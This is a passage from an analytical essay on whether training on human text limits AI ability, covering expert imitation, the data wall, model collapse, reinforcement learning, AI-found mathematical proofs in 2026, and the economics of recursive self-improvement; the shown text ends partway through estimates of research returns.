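A model that imitates several writers can outperform each of them if they write mostly about what they know best. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 40% of the time, and a doctor is the other way round. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 65%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field and 20% of the text about the other's, a model that copies the mixture will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the time in both fields. It therefore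 beats both writers on the test, even at a temperature of 1. If both wrote equally about the two fields, the model would score 65%, and if each wrote 80% of the text about the other's field, it would score 50%.

Abreu and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. With two experts, the model can beat both only if each tends to write more where they are more accurate than the other. In their experiments, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model answered almost everything correctly.

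Combining facts is harder when no single person knows all of them. Suppose one writer knows which architect designed a theater, and another knows where that architect was born. Someone who has read both can say where the theater's designer was born, although neither writer can. Abreu and colleagues tested a model with a billion weights on such questions. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a crude guessing rule. Rewording the training text in varied ways raised this to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step before answering, it got more than 60% right, because each step then needed only a fact that some expert had written down. The small model could therefore combine facts from different writers, but not reliably, and much of this ability came from reasoning while answering rather than from training alone.

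Cunningham's post distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman". A model might beat the average person, the best single person overall, or, for every question, whichever person is best at that question. Canceling errors and imitating the right specialist can achieve the first two, but not the third. To achieve the third, a model has to combine knowledge that nobody has put together, find patterns that people missed, or use knowledge that people have but can't express. In 2023, Cunningham could not find a clear question that a language model answered reliably and no human could answer. On some tasks there could be no such question, because people's judgment is the standard of correctness. For example, an ordinary sentence means whatever competent speakers take it to mean.

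The imitation argument fails as an objection to AGI. A model that imitates the right specialist in each field would go well beyond the median human if it also had the practical abilities that present systems lack. The argument has more force against superintelligence, which would have to outperform groups of experts. Such groups can already take votes and pass each question to the member who knows most about it. A model would do this much faster and more cheaply, but if it did only what a well-organized group does, speed would be its main advantage. Superintelligence would also require discoveries the group would not make, and Abreu and colleagues say their account leaves out the discovery of new skills.

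### How much human text is left

Even if human text sets no ceiling on ability, developers need a lot of it. The data wall is the point at which the supply of new human text no longer keeps up with pretraining. Elon Musk has said the human data for training AI is exhausted, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects that description.

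*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of the usable stock of public human text. It put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), or about 240 trillion words, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The estimate leaves out low-quality text and allows for using the same text several times. The study gave an 80% chance that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. This remains the standard figure, and *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, still cited it in October 2026.

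In an earlier version of the study, Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It moved the date later because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as books and scientific papers, which made the stock of usable text about five times larger. They had also found that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss, which enlarged the stock by another factor of two to five.

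The date also depends on how developers use their computing power. A given amount of computing power produces the best model at a particular ratio of text to model size. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than this, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. Epoch calculated that the stock of text would last until 2027 if developers used five times the best ratio of text per weight, and only until 2025 if they used a hundred times that ratio.

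A shortage of text does not seem to have been the main limit on Anthropic's models in 2026, most of which, Anthropic disclosed, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch estimates that, at the best balance of text and weights, the full stock of text would be enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a size it expected developers to reach in 2028. The text a run needs grows with the square root of its computing power, so a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is 500 times smaller, needs about 1/22 of the stock, or roughly 13 trillion tokens. With ten times as much text per weight, about what Meta used for its Llama 3 model, it needs 42 trillion. If training runs grew fourfold a year from there, they would use up the stock in roughly three to four and a half years, around 2029 to 2031. The largest runs are probably bigger than 10²⁶ operations and would use up the stock sooner.

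Developers are nevertheless looking hard for more human text. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (钛媒体, July 2026) reports that AI companies were buying used books in orders of a thousand to a million, and that some booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the web's content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

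Reaching the data wall would slow pretraining but not stop it. Developers could keep making models larger while training them on the same text. Epoch estimates that this could improve models by as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power would with the best balance of model size and data. That is a little over three years of growth at fourfold a year. Once the gains level off, developers would need better methods, such as learning more from each piece of text, training on images and video, or generating new text. Epoch expects such efforts to succeed, since companies will spend more on them as text becomes scarce.

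A plateau from lack of text could also come below human ability or well above it, because the number of words people have published doesn't determine how much a model can learn from them. The data wall is therefore a better reason to expect a delay than a stall at the level of a human expert.

### Training on text that models wrote

The obvious substitute for human text is synthetic text, which models write and which is already widespread on the web, whether or not developers want it. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship.

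*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on model output could go wrong. If each model trains only on the output of the one before, rare things disappear first. If a fact appears in one sentence out of a thousand, a sample of a thousand sentences will leave it out with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. When that happens, the next model never sees the fact, so no later model can recover it. As the process repeats, the output becomes more uniform and fills up with errors from earlier models. This degradation is known as model collapse.

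The researchers tested it on a language model with 125 million weights. They trained the first version on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next version on the replacement, and so on. Later versions got worse at predicting the original articles and produced sentences that the first version would never have written. When the researchers also trained each version on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

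Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that replacing all the old data is unrealistic, because the text people have already written still exists when models write more. They trained successive language models on simple children's stories, either replacing the dataset with each model's stories or adding those stories to it. When they replaced the data, the error rose from one generation to the next, and by the eighth, one model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they added to the data, the error stayed level or fell.

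They also proved a version of the result for a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation adds a fresh error. If new data replaces the old, the errors add up as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. If new data is added to the old, they add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the dataset grows just as fast but contains only synthetic data, they add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which also grows without limit, but more slowly. A larger dataset is therefore not enough without the original data.

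| Generation | Error if new data replaces old | Error if the dataset grows but is all synthetic | Largest error if all data stays in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other statistical models.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that mixing real and synthetic data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Much of the conflict comes from what each group measured. The comparison behind the *Strong Model Collapse* finding held the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaced a real one, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept every real example and added synthetic ones.

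Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of "collapse" in 28 papers. An error that levels off at 1.64 times its starting value is collapse under a definition that counts any worsening, but not under one that requires the error to grow forever. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming scenarios assume conditions unlike those at leading AI companies, which keep their old data and add better data to it. They take the loss of rare material more seriously. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a mild form of this loss in a model that generated pictures of faces, which stopped producing details such as glasses even when all the data was kept.

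Nobody knows exactly how much human text is needed for training to remain stable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that the share of real data has to stay high enough, while Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reports on a study in which even tiny amounts seemed to suffice. The question is less urgent than it sounds because developers can keep the text they collected before 2022, when few web pages came from language models. It is harder to get reliable text about anything that has happened since.

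Training on model output can avoid collapse without making the next model better. A model's unselected output contains no information about the world beyond what was in its training data and prompts. Rewording that information can still help the next model learn, as it did slightly in the two-step questions about the fictional world. To teach the next model something new, developers have to add information from elsewhere, usually by selecting or correcting what the model writes. In 2024 Epoch found that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

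For other subjects, companies increasingly pay experts to help create training data. 姚 describes how the data company Snorkel AI builds its datasets. Specialists set the standards, programs apply them to a few real examples to produce many more, and a controlled amount of AI-written text fills the gaps. In one project, specialists at a cancer hospital wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and checked the results against 3,200 records that experts had labeled by hand. The resulting model identified a type of breast cancer with 93% accuracy. Such data can bring a model up to the specialists' standard in fields with little public text. Training a model to surpass the specialists requires some way to recognize answers better than theirs.

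## What models learn from trial and feedback

The rules of a board game determine who won, so it doesn't take an expert to recognize better play. A system can try moves that no teacher showed it and keep the ones that win. Some game programs surpassed their human teachers this way. Developers now train language models in a similar way on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check easily and reliably.

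### How AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from a large library of human games as well as from playing against itself. Yann LeCun argued at the time that it was not true AI because it relied on human examples, as If Anyone Builds It recounts. DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all and surpassed the best human players after three days of training. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method:

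1. A neural network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win. At first these are little better than random guesses.
2. A search program uses the guesses to explore possible continuations. It spends most of its time on moves that the network favors or that have turned out well so far.
3. The system plays a move that the search favors, and carries on for both sides until the rules decide the winner.
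4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats.

For example, the network might give one move a probability of 60% and another 10%. The search finds that the first move loses a piece four turns later, so it ends up spending 70% of its time on the second. Training then pushes the network's probability for the second move toward 70%. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts with the better move and can use the time saved to look further ahead.

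The cycle works only if searching finds better moves than the network's first guess. In AlphaGo Zero, it found much better ones. On DeepMind's rating scale, the program scored 3,055 when it played the network's first choice and 5,185 when it searched.

DeepMind also trained a similar network on games by human experts. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training. In Go, training to win produced stronger play than training to predict human moves.

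Go suits this method unusually well. The rules provide a perfect simulator, so DeepMind could generate millions of games in three days. A program that plays itself also always has an opponent of its own strength. A system that designs drugs would have none of these advantages.

### Reinforcement learning in language models

In one common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, say sixteen. A program gives each solution a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the sixteen are right, the average is 0.125, so the right solutions score +0.875 and the wrong ones −0.125. Training then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely. If all sixteen are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

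In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, a pretrained model it had trained further without worked examples, mainly by rewarding correct answers. During this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. It also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own mistakes, although nobody had shown it how during this training.

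R1-Zero had no separate search program, but it could do something similar in its written reasoning by trying an approach, detecting that it had failed and trying another. Unlike AlphaZero, it also started from a model trained on human text, so its first attempts resembled what people write.

### Whether the training adds ability

Since a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves, reinforcement learning may just make it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Under their measure, pass@k, a problem is solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

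The invented figures below show why the number of attempts matters. The base model, which has had only pretraining, has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. The trained model has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 60% |

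Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. When a smaller model was given 1,024 attempts at each of the thirty AIME problems from 2024, the base version solved every problem that the trained version solved, plus four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what this training can achieve. Training on a stronger model's solutions, known as distillation, did add new patterns of reasoning.

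Every answer on the AIME test is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed blindly 1,024 times would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of hitting the right answer at least once. Wen and colleagues therefore required the reasoning to be correct as well as the answer in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). On that measure, the trained models kept their lead at every number of attempts. But guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, because they found the same pattern in programming, where a blind guess almost never passes the tests.

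Longer training also changed the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some of the puzzles that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some familiar mathematics problems, training brought little or no gain when the models were allowed many attempts.

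*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do, if the training follows a curriculum that orders problems by difficulty. A model that fails all sixteen attempts at a hard problem learns nothing from it, but practice on easier problems may raise its chance of success enough for the hard one to start producing useful scores.

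Together, these studies suggest that short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable, and that longer or better-ordered training can add abilities. They all tested models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the balance between these two effects in the leading models.

Training can also make a large difference just by making a model more reliable at steps it can already take. If a proof has 100 hard steps and the base model finds the right step half the time, it would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, far more than anyone could run. If training raised the rate to 99% per step, the model would complete the proof in 37% of attempts.

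Developers can also repeat the process. If they add verified solutions to the next base model's training data, that model may solve in one attempt what used to take a thousand. It can then start on harder problems. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero's cycle, in which the network learns from the results of a search and then guides a better search. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about a single round of training, the limit they found could rise with each new base model.

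### Three proofs from autumn 2026

Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model. It had begun training the model on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

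One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002. It concerns problems like coloring a map where each country gets one of a fixed set of colors, and each border has a rule that matches every color on one side with exactly one color on the other. If some coloring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing one country's color settles its neighbors' colors, and theirs in turn. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when even the best coloring breaks a few rules. With enough colors, he proposed, no fast algorithm could distinguish a map where some coloring obeys 99% of the rules from one where no coloring obeys more than 1%, unless a huge class of other hard problems also has fast algorithms.

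Under the same assumption, the proof shows that for many optimization problems, a standard method already gives the best approximation any fast algorithm can guarantee. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. In messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson, published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing out a choice at great length so that a few random checks will expose a false entry. Researchers had relied on two kinds, the long code and the short code, and the AI's was neither. Specialists had also been making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three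 of them rushed out a milestone result when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

Later that month, AI systems at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for *n* variables so that every condition in a list holds. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so a better method could reduce the exponent, but not below a fixed fraction of *n*. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)) steps, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). As *n* grows, that exponent shrinks relative to *n* and eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c* above zero.

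The improvement has no practical use, but the problem was whether such an algorithm could exist. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

OpenAI credited its model with the refutation, and Anthropic soon published another, which Genewein and colleagues credit to Claude. The researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then wrote follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity over the best possible bound. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simplification.

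The third result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes up to *n* stays very close to a known formula, with an error not much larger than √*n*. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in four pages that he had proved it with Claude (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The formal proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to extract its ideas. Because Alpöge was more closely involved, the proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the October 6 results that came from a single prompt.

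AI's range in mathematics also widened during the autumn. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that nearly all the famous problems AI had solved called for a counterexample, an object that breaks a supposed rule. AI could also prove difficult but less famous theorems. If that pattern had continued, a fast search for unusual objects could have explained AI's success.

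By late November, that explanation no longer fit. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. The theorem states that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute a certain function of a table of numbers, so a proof has to rule out every possible small circuit. The next day, OpenAI proved that the best method of multiplying two *n* × *n* tables takes about *n*^(9/4) steps for large *n*. The method taught in school takes about *n*³. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he hadn't expected proving any minimum above *n*² to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the field's most famous open problem.

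### Which versions of the text ceiling they refute

"Human text limits AI to human ability" can mean several things, and the proofs refute only some of them.

| Version of the claim | What the 2026 proofs show |
| --- | --- |
| A model trained on human text can give only answers that people have already written | False |
| Such a model can't beat the best people at any serious intellectual task | False, at least in mathematics |
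| Pretraining alone can't take a model past the best people | Nothing, since the models also had later training and test-time compute |
| A model can't pass people at tasks without a cheap check | Nothing |
| A model can't form fundamentally new concepts | Disputed |

The second row matters most for the prediction of a stall, because the imitation argument implies it. Specialists had tried to solve these problems for decades and had strong incentives to succeed. Speed and cheap labor may explain part of AI's advantage, since a model can follow far more lines of attack than a person, but a proof found this way is still one that people had failed to find.

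### The abstraction barrier

A skeptic can accept all this and still argue that the models only rearrange concepts that people gave them. Genewein and colleagues list this among the possible obstacles to superintelligence and call it the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones. It comes from one of them, Alexander Lerchner, who bases it on a philosophical argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026):

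1. Physical processes are continuous, and nothing in them marks out symbols. A voltage in a chip counts as a 0 or a 1 only under someone's description.
2. Only a being with experiences can divide the world into meaningful symbols in this way.
3. A system that only computes therefore works with symbols that someone else supplied, and can't create basic new ones.

Lerchner's paper is mainly about whether AI could be conscious, as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) emphasizes in defending it. The claim about ability needs an extra step, which is doubtful. Even if a chip computes only under someone's description, its physical behavior doesn't depend on that description. A network could develop an internal signal that tracks some regularity no person has noticed, and use it to make better predictions. Lerchner could deny that the signal means anything to the network, but the predictions would be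 just as good, in the same way that a computer's proof of a theorem is a real proof.

Even without this argument, the barrier could come from present training methods. Genewein and colleagues imagine developers training a modern model on as much text as usual, but on text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

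They are probably right, but nobody in 1680 could have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of theory and experiment to get from Newton to Einstein, while the imagined model has only text to learn from. A fairer test would be whether it could get from Kepler's laws and Galileo's experiments to Newton's mechanics, the next step that people took. The studies in which models learned to predict orbits without recovering Newton's mechanics suggest that prediction alone may not be enough even for that step.

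Demis Hassabis has proposed a version of the test in which a model's knowledge stops in 1911 and researchers see whether it can find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Researchers at the University of Zurich have already trained a series of models, Ranke-4B, on text from before set years, the earliest of which is 1913, so that historians could study the outlook of the time. But these models have only four billion weights and learned from 80 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the roughly 13 trillion that would be optimal for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If such a model failed to find relativity, its small size would be enough to explain the failure. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models use, so a full-scale test may be impossible without a method that learns more from each page.

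AlphaZero is better evidence against the strong claim that computation can't produce new concepts. Schut and colleagues (2023) searched its internals for patterns that affected its play but were missing from human games, then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports that the grandmasters learned the concepts. A defender of the barrier can reply that people supplied the board and the rules, so AlphaZero never had to divide the raw world into categories itself. That reply is fair for physics or biology, but it narrows the hypothesis considerably, because the hypothesis then allows new concepts in any field where people have already written down the basic rules, including most of mathematics and programming.

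Genewein and colleagues note that superintelligence might be possible even if there is a real barrier, since many fast AI systems working together could still become far more capable than a single person. They also suggest training AI through direct interaction with the physical world. The AI would then have to test new concepts by experiment, which would slow progress to the pace of the experiments but not stop it.

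### New concepts or new combinations

Some of the year's results look like new combinations of old ideas. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Its proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and people substantially improved the result within weeks.

The code in the Unique Games proof is the best candidate for a new concept, since a leading specialist didn't recognize it. But this is weak evidence, because a clumsy combination of known parts can also look unfamiliar. Moshkovitz thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural code.

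The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was probably closer to a combination of existing ideas than to a new theory. Experts restated it in simpler terms within days, which would have been harder if it had needed an unfamiliar theory. Two companies also published their own refutations in the same week, which might mean the necessary ideas were already in the literature. Independent discovery doesn't prove this, though, because Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, and few people would call calculus a mere combination of existing ideas.

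Whether one can define the new idea in old terms doesn't settle the matter either. Mathematicians can define the whole of calculus using only numbers and sets, and every definition in a Lean proof reduces to a few basic ones. A better test is what the idea does afterwards. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes abstraction as turning a recurring structure into a reusable building block, which can make new thoughts possible as well as summarize old ones. That suggests some things researchers could check:

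- whether the idea shortens proofs of other problems, including ones the model wasn't working on
- whether people who learn it can solve problems they couldn't solve before, as a test of the grandmasters could show
- whether the model uses it again without a prompt to do so
- whether it leads to good questions that nobody could have stated earlier.

It is too early to apply these tests to proofs that few people yet understand. The next few years may also settle a disagreement over P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still believes this problem needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. Three weeks later, after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson wrote that he felt a proof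 of P ≠ NP was not far off. If AI soon proves P ≠ NP without help, Fortnow's version of the barrier will have been wrong.

The distinction may also matter less to whether AI stalls than skeptics suppose. Much of the best human science combines old ideas, as when Descartes applied algebra to geometry. People have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, because no one can master more than a few fields. An AI that could only combine existing ideas, but across every field at once, might still go well beyond the human level before it ran out of combinations.

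### Tasks without a cheap check

Models still fall short mostly on work that no program can score. METR, Epoch AI and Kapoor and colleagues all found that models did much worse on such work than on verifiable tasks. The Unique Games paper shows the same gap. Its proof passed Lean's check, but Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and unexplained uses of earlier work. A computer can check each step of a proof, but there is no equally reliable test of whether a reader will follow it.

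People also chose the problems, since AI was answering questions that Khot, Erdős and Riemann had asked. Judging whether a question is worth asking is harder to automate than scoring an answer. A program could generate a million conjectures overnight and find out which are true, but it would have no simple way to identify the important ones.

Developers can have people or other models grade work that no program can check. This doesn't limit a model to the graders' ability, because recognizing good work is often easier than producing it. A reader who can't write a novel can still tell which of two is better. Grading works less well when the graders can't tell which answer is better, or when they reward work that only looks good. The best experts may disagree for years about a ten-year business plan or a new theory of history. In such fields, graders can train a model to write what experts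 admire, but can't reliably train it to be right when the experts are wrong.

Forecasting is more open-ended than writing a formal proof but less so than writing a business plan. A forecaster has to weigh conflicting evidence and judge how much to trust each source, and open-ended work requires similar judgment.

But forecasts can also be checked against outcomes, although the outcomes come late and a single one is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who gives it 60% will still score better than one who gives it 70% whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. With the usual logarithmic scoring, it takes around 350 independent questions of this kind before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice the typical random variation. A proof checker, by contrast, can determine whether a proof is valid from that proof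 alone. Developers can avoid the delay by training a model on past questions whose outcomes came after its training text ends, so that it can't have memorized them. They can't do the same for decisions that nobody recorded or plans that nobody tried.

| Task | When the result comes | How much one result reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | Within minutes or hours | Whether the proof is valid |
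| Program with tests | Within minutes | Whether it passes, though tests can miss faults |
| Forecast | After weeks or years | Very little, so it takes hundreds of questions |
| Company strategy | After years | Little, since nobody sees what another strategy would have done |
| Choice of research question | After years or decades | Little, and experts may still disagree |

Forecasting therefore weakens the claim that AI can improve only at tasks that can be checked instantly, but it doesn't show that AI can improve at tasks that can't be checked at all. The tasks in the last two rows are the hardest to learn through trial and feedback, unless skills from checkable work carry over. Some probably do, since planning and noticing mistakes are useful in almost any task, but the poor results on open-ended work suggest that this effect has been limited so far.

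If that continues, AI could become far better than people at mathematics and programming while its judgment stays near the human level, which would fall short of superintelligence as defined here. Such an AI might still speed up AI research, which includes many tasks that a computer can score, such as making a training program run faster.

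## When self-improvement speeds up and when it slows down

If AI takes over much of AI research, recursive self-improvement might bring it from human level to superintelligence within a few years. But each round of improvement might instead yield less than the one before, in which case AI could automate its own development and still stall not far above the best human researchers.

### The argument from Good and Chalmers

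The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in 2010. Its main steps are:

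1. People will build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. That AI will design a successor more capable than itself, and each successor will do the same.
3. Each gain in ability yields at least a proportionate gain in the next round.
4. Therefore, after enough rounds, AI will be far more capable than any human.

Most of the dispute is about the third step, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The second step isn't enough without it, because improvements can continue forever and still add up to little. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Even an endless series leaves AI only about 21% better than at the start. If every round instead adds 10%, fifty rounds make AI about 117 times as capable.

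Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He observes that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at designing things than the average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains will stay proportionate through many later rounds. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

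Both objections are sound. Better evidence would come from how much work each successive improvement in AI has taken. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so researchers usually measure software efficiency instead. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled.

### What decides whether the loop speeds up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the condition with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen papers, the four copies need four and a half months. Progress is slowing because each doubling takes longer than the last.

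If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, the AIs finish them in 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the number of AI researchers is growing faster than the difficulty.

The general rule takes only a little algebra. Let *E* be software efficiency and *C* the total research effort so far, and suppose that

*E* is proportional to *C*^*r*, and effort per month is proportional to *E*.

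The exponent *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total effort. For efficiency to double, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. That ratio is below 1 when *r* is above 1, so the loop speeds up. When *r* is below 1, it slows down. The table starts from a first doubling of twelve months.

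| Doubling | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 7.6 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 6.0 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 12 | 39.4 |
| All five | 40 months | 60 months | 119 months |

At *r* = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than about 58 months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency within five years. Since that can't happen, at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before then. The assumptions are:

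- AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, twice as many AI researchers produce less than twice the effort.
- The stock of chips is fixed, so every gain comes from software.
- Twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, without duplicating each other's work.
- *r* stays constant, although it has to fall toward zero as software approaches the best possible use of the hardware.
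- Research needs only researchers. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the condition on *r* holds only if AI labor can substitute for the computing power that experiments use.
- Every improvement takes effect at once.

Most of these assumptions make the loop look stronger than it would be, but assuming a fixed stock of chips makes it look weaker, since companies would presumably keep buying more.

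### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.24 doublings of effort, so *r* is 1.07.

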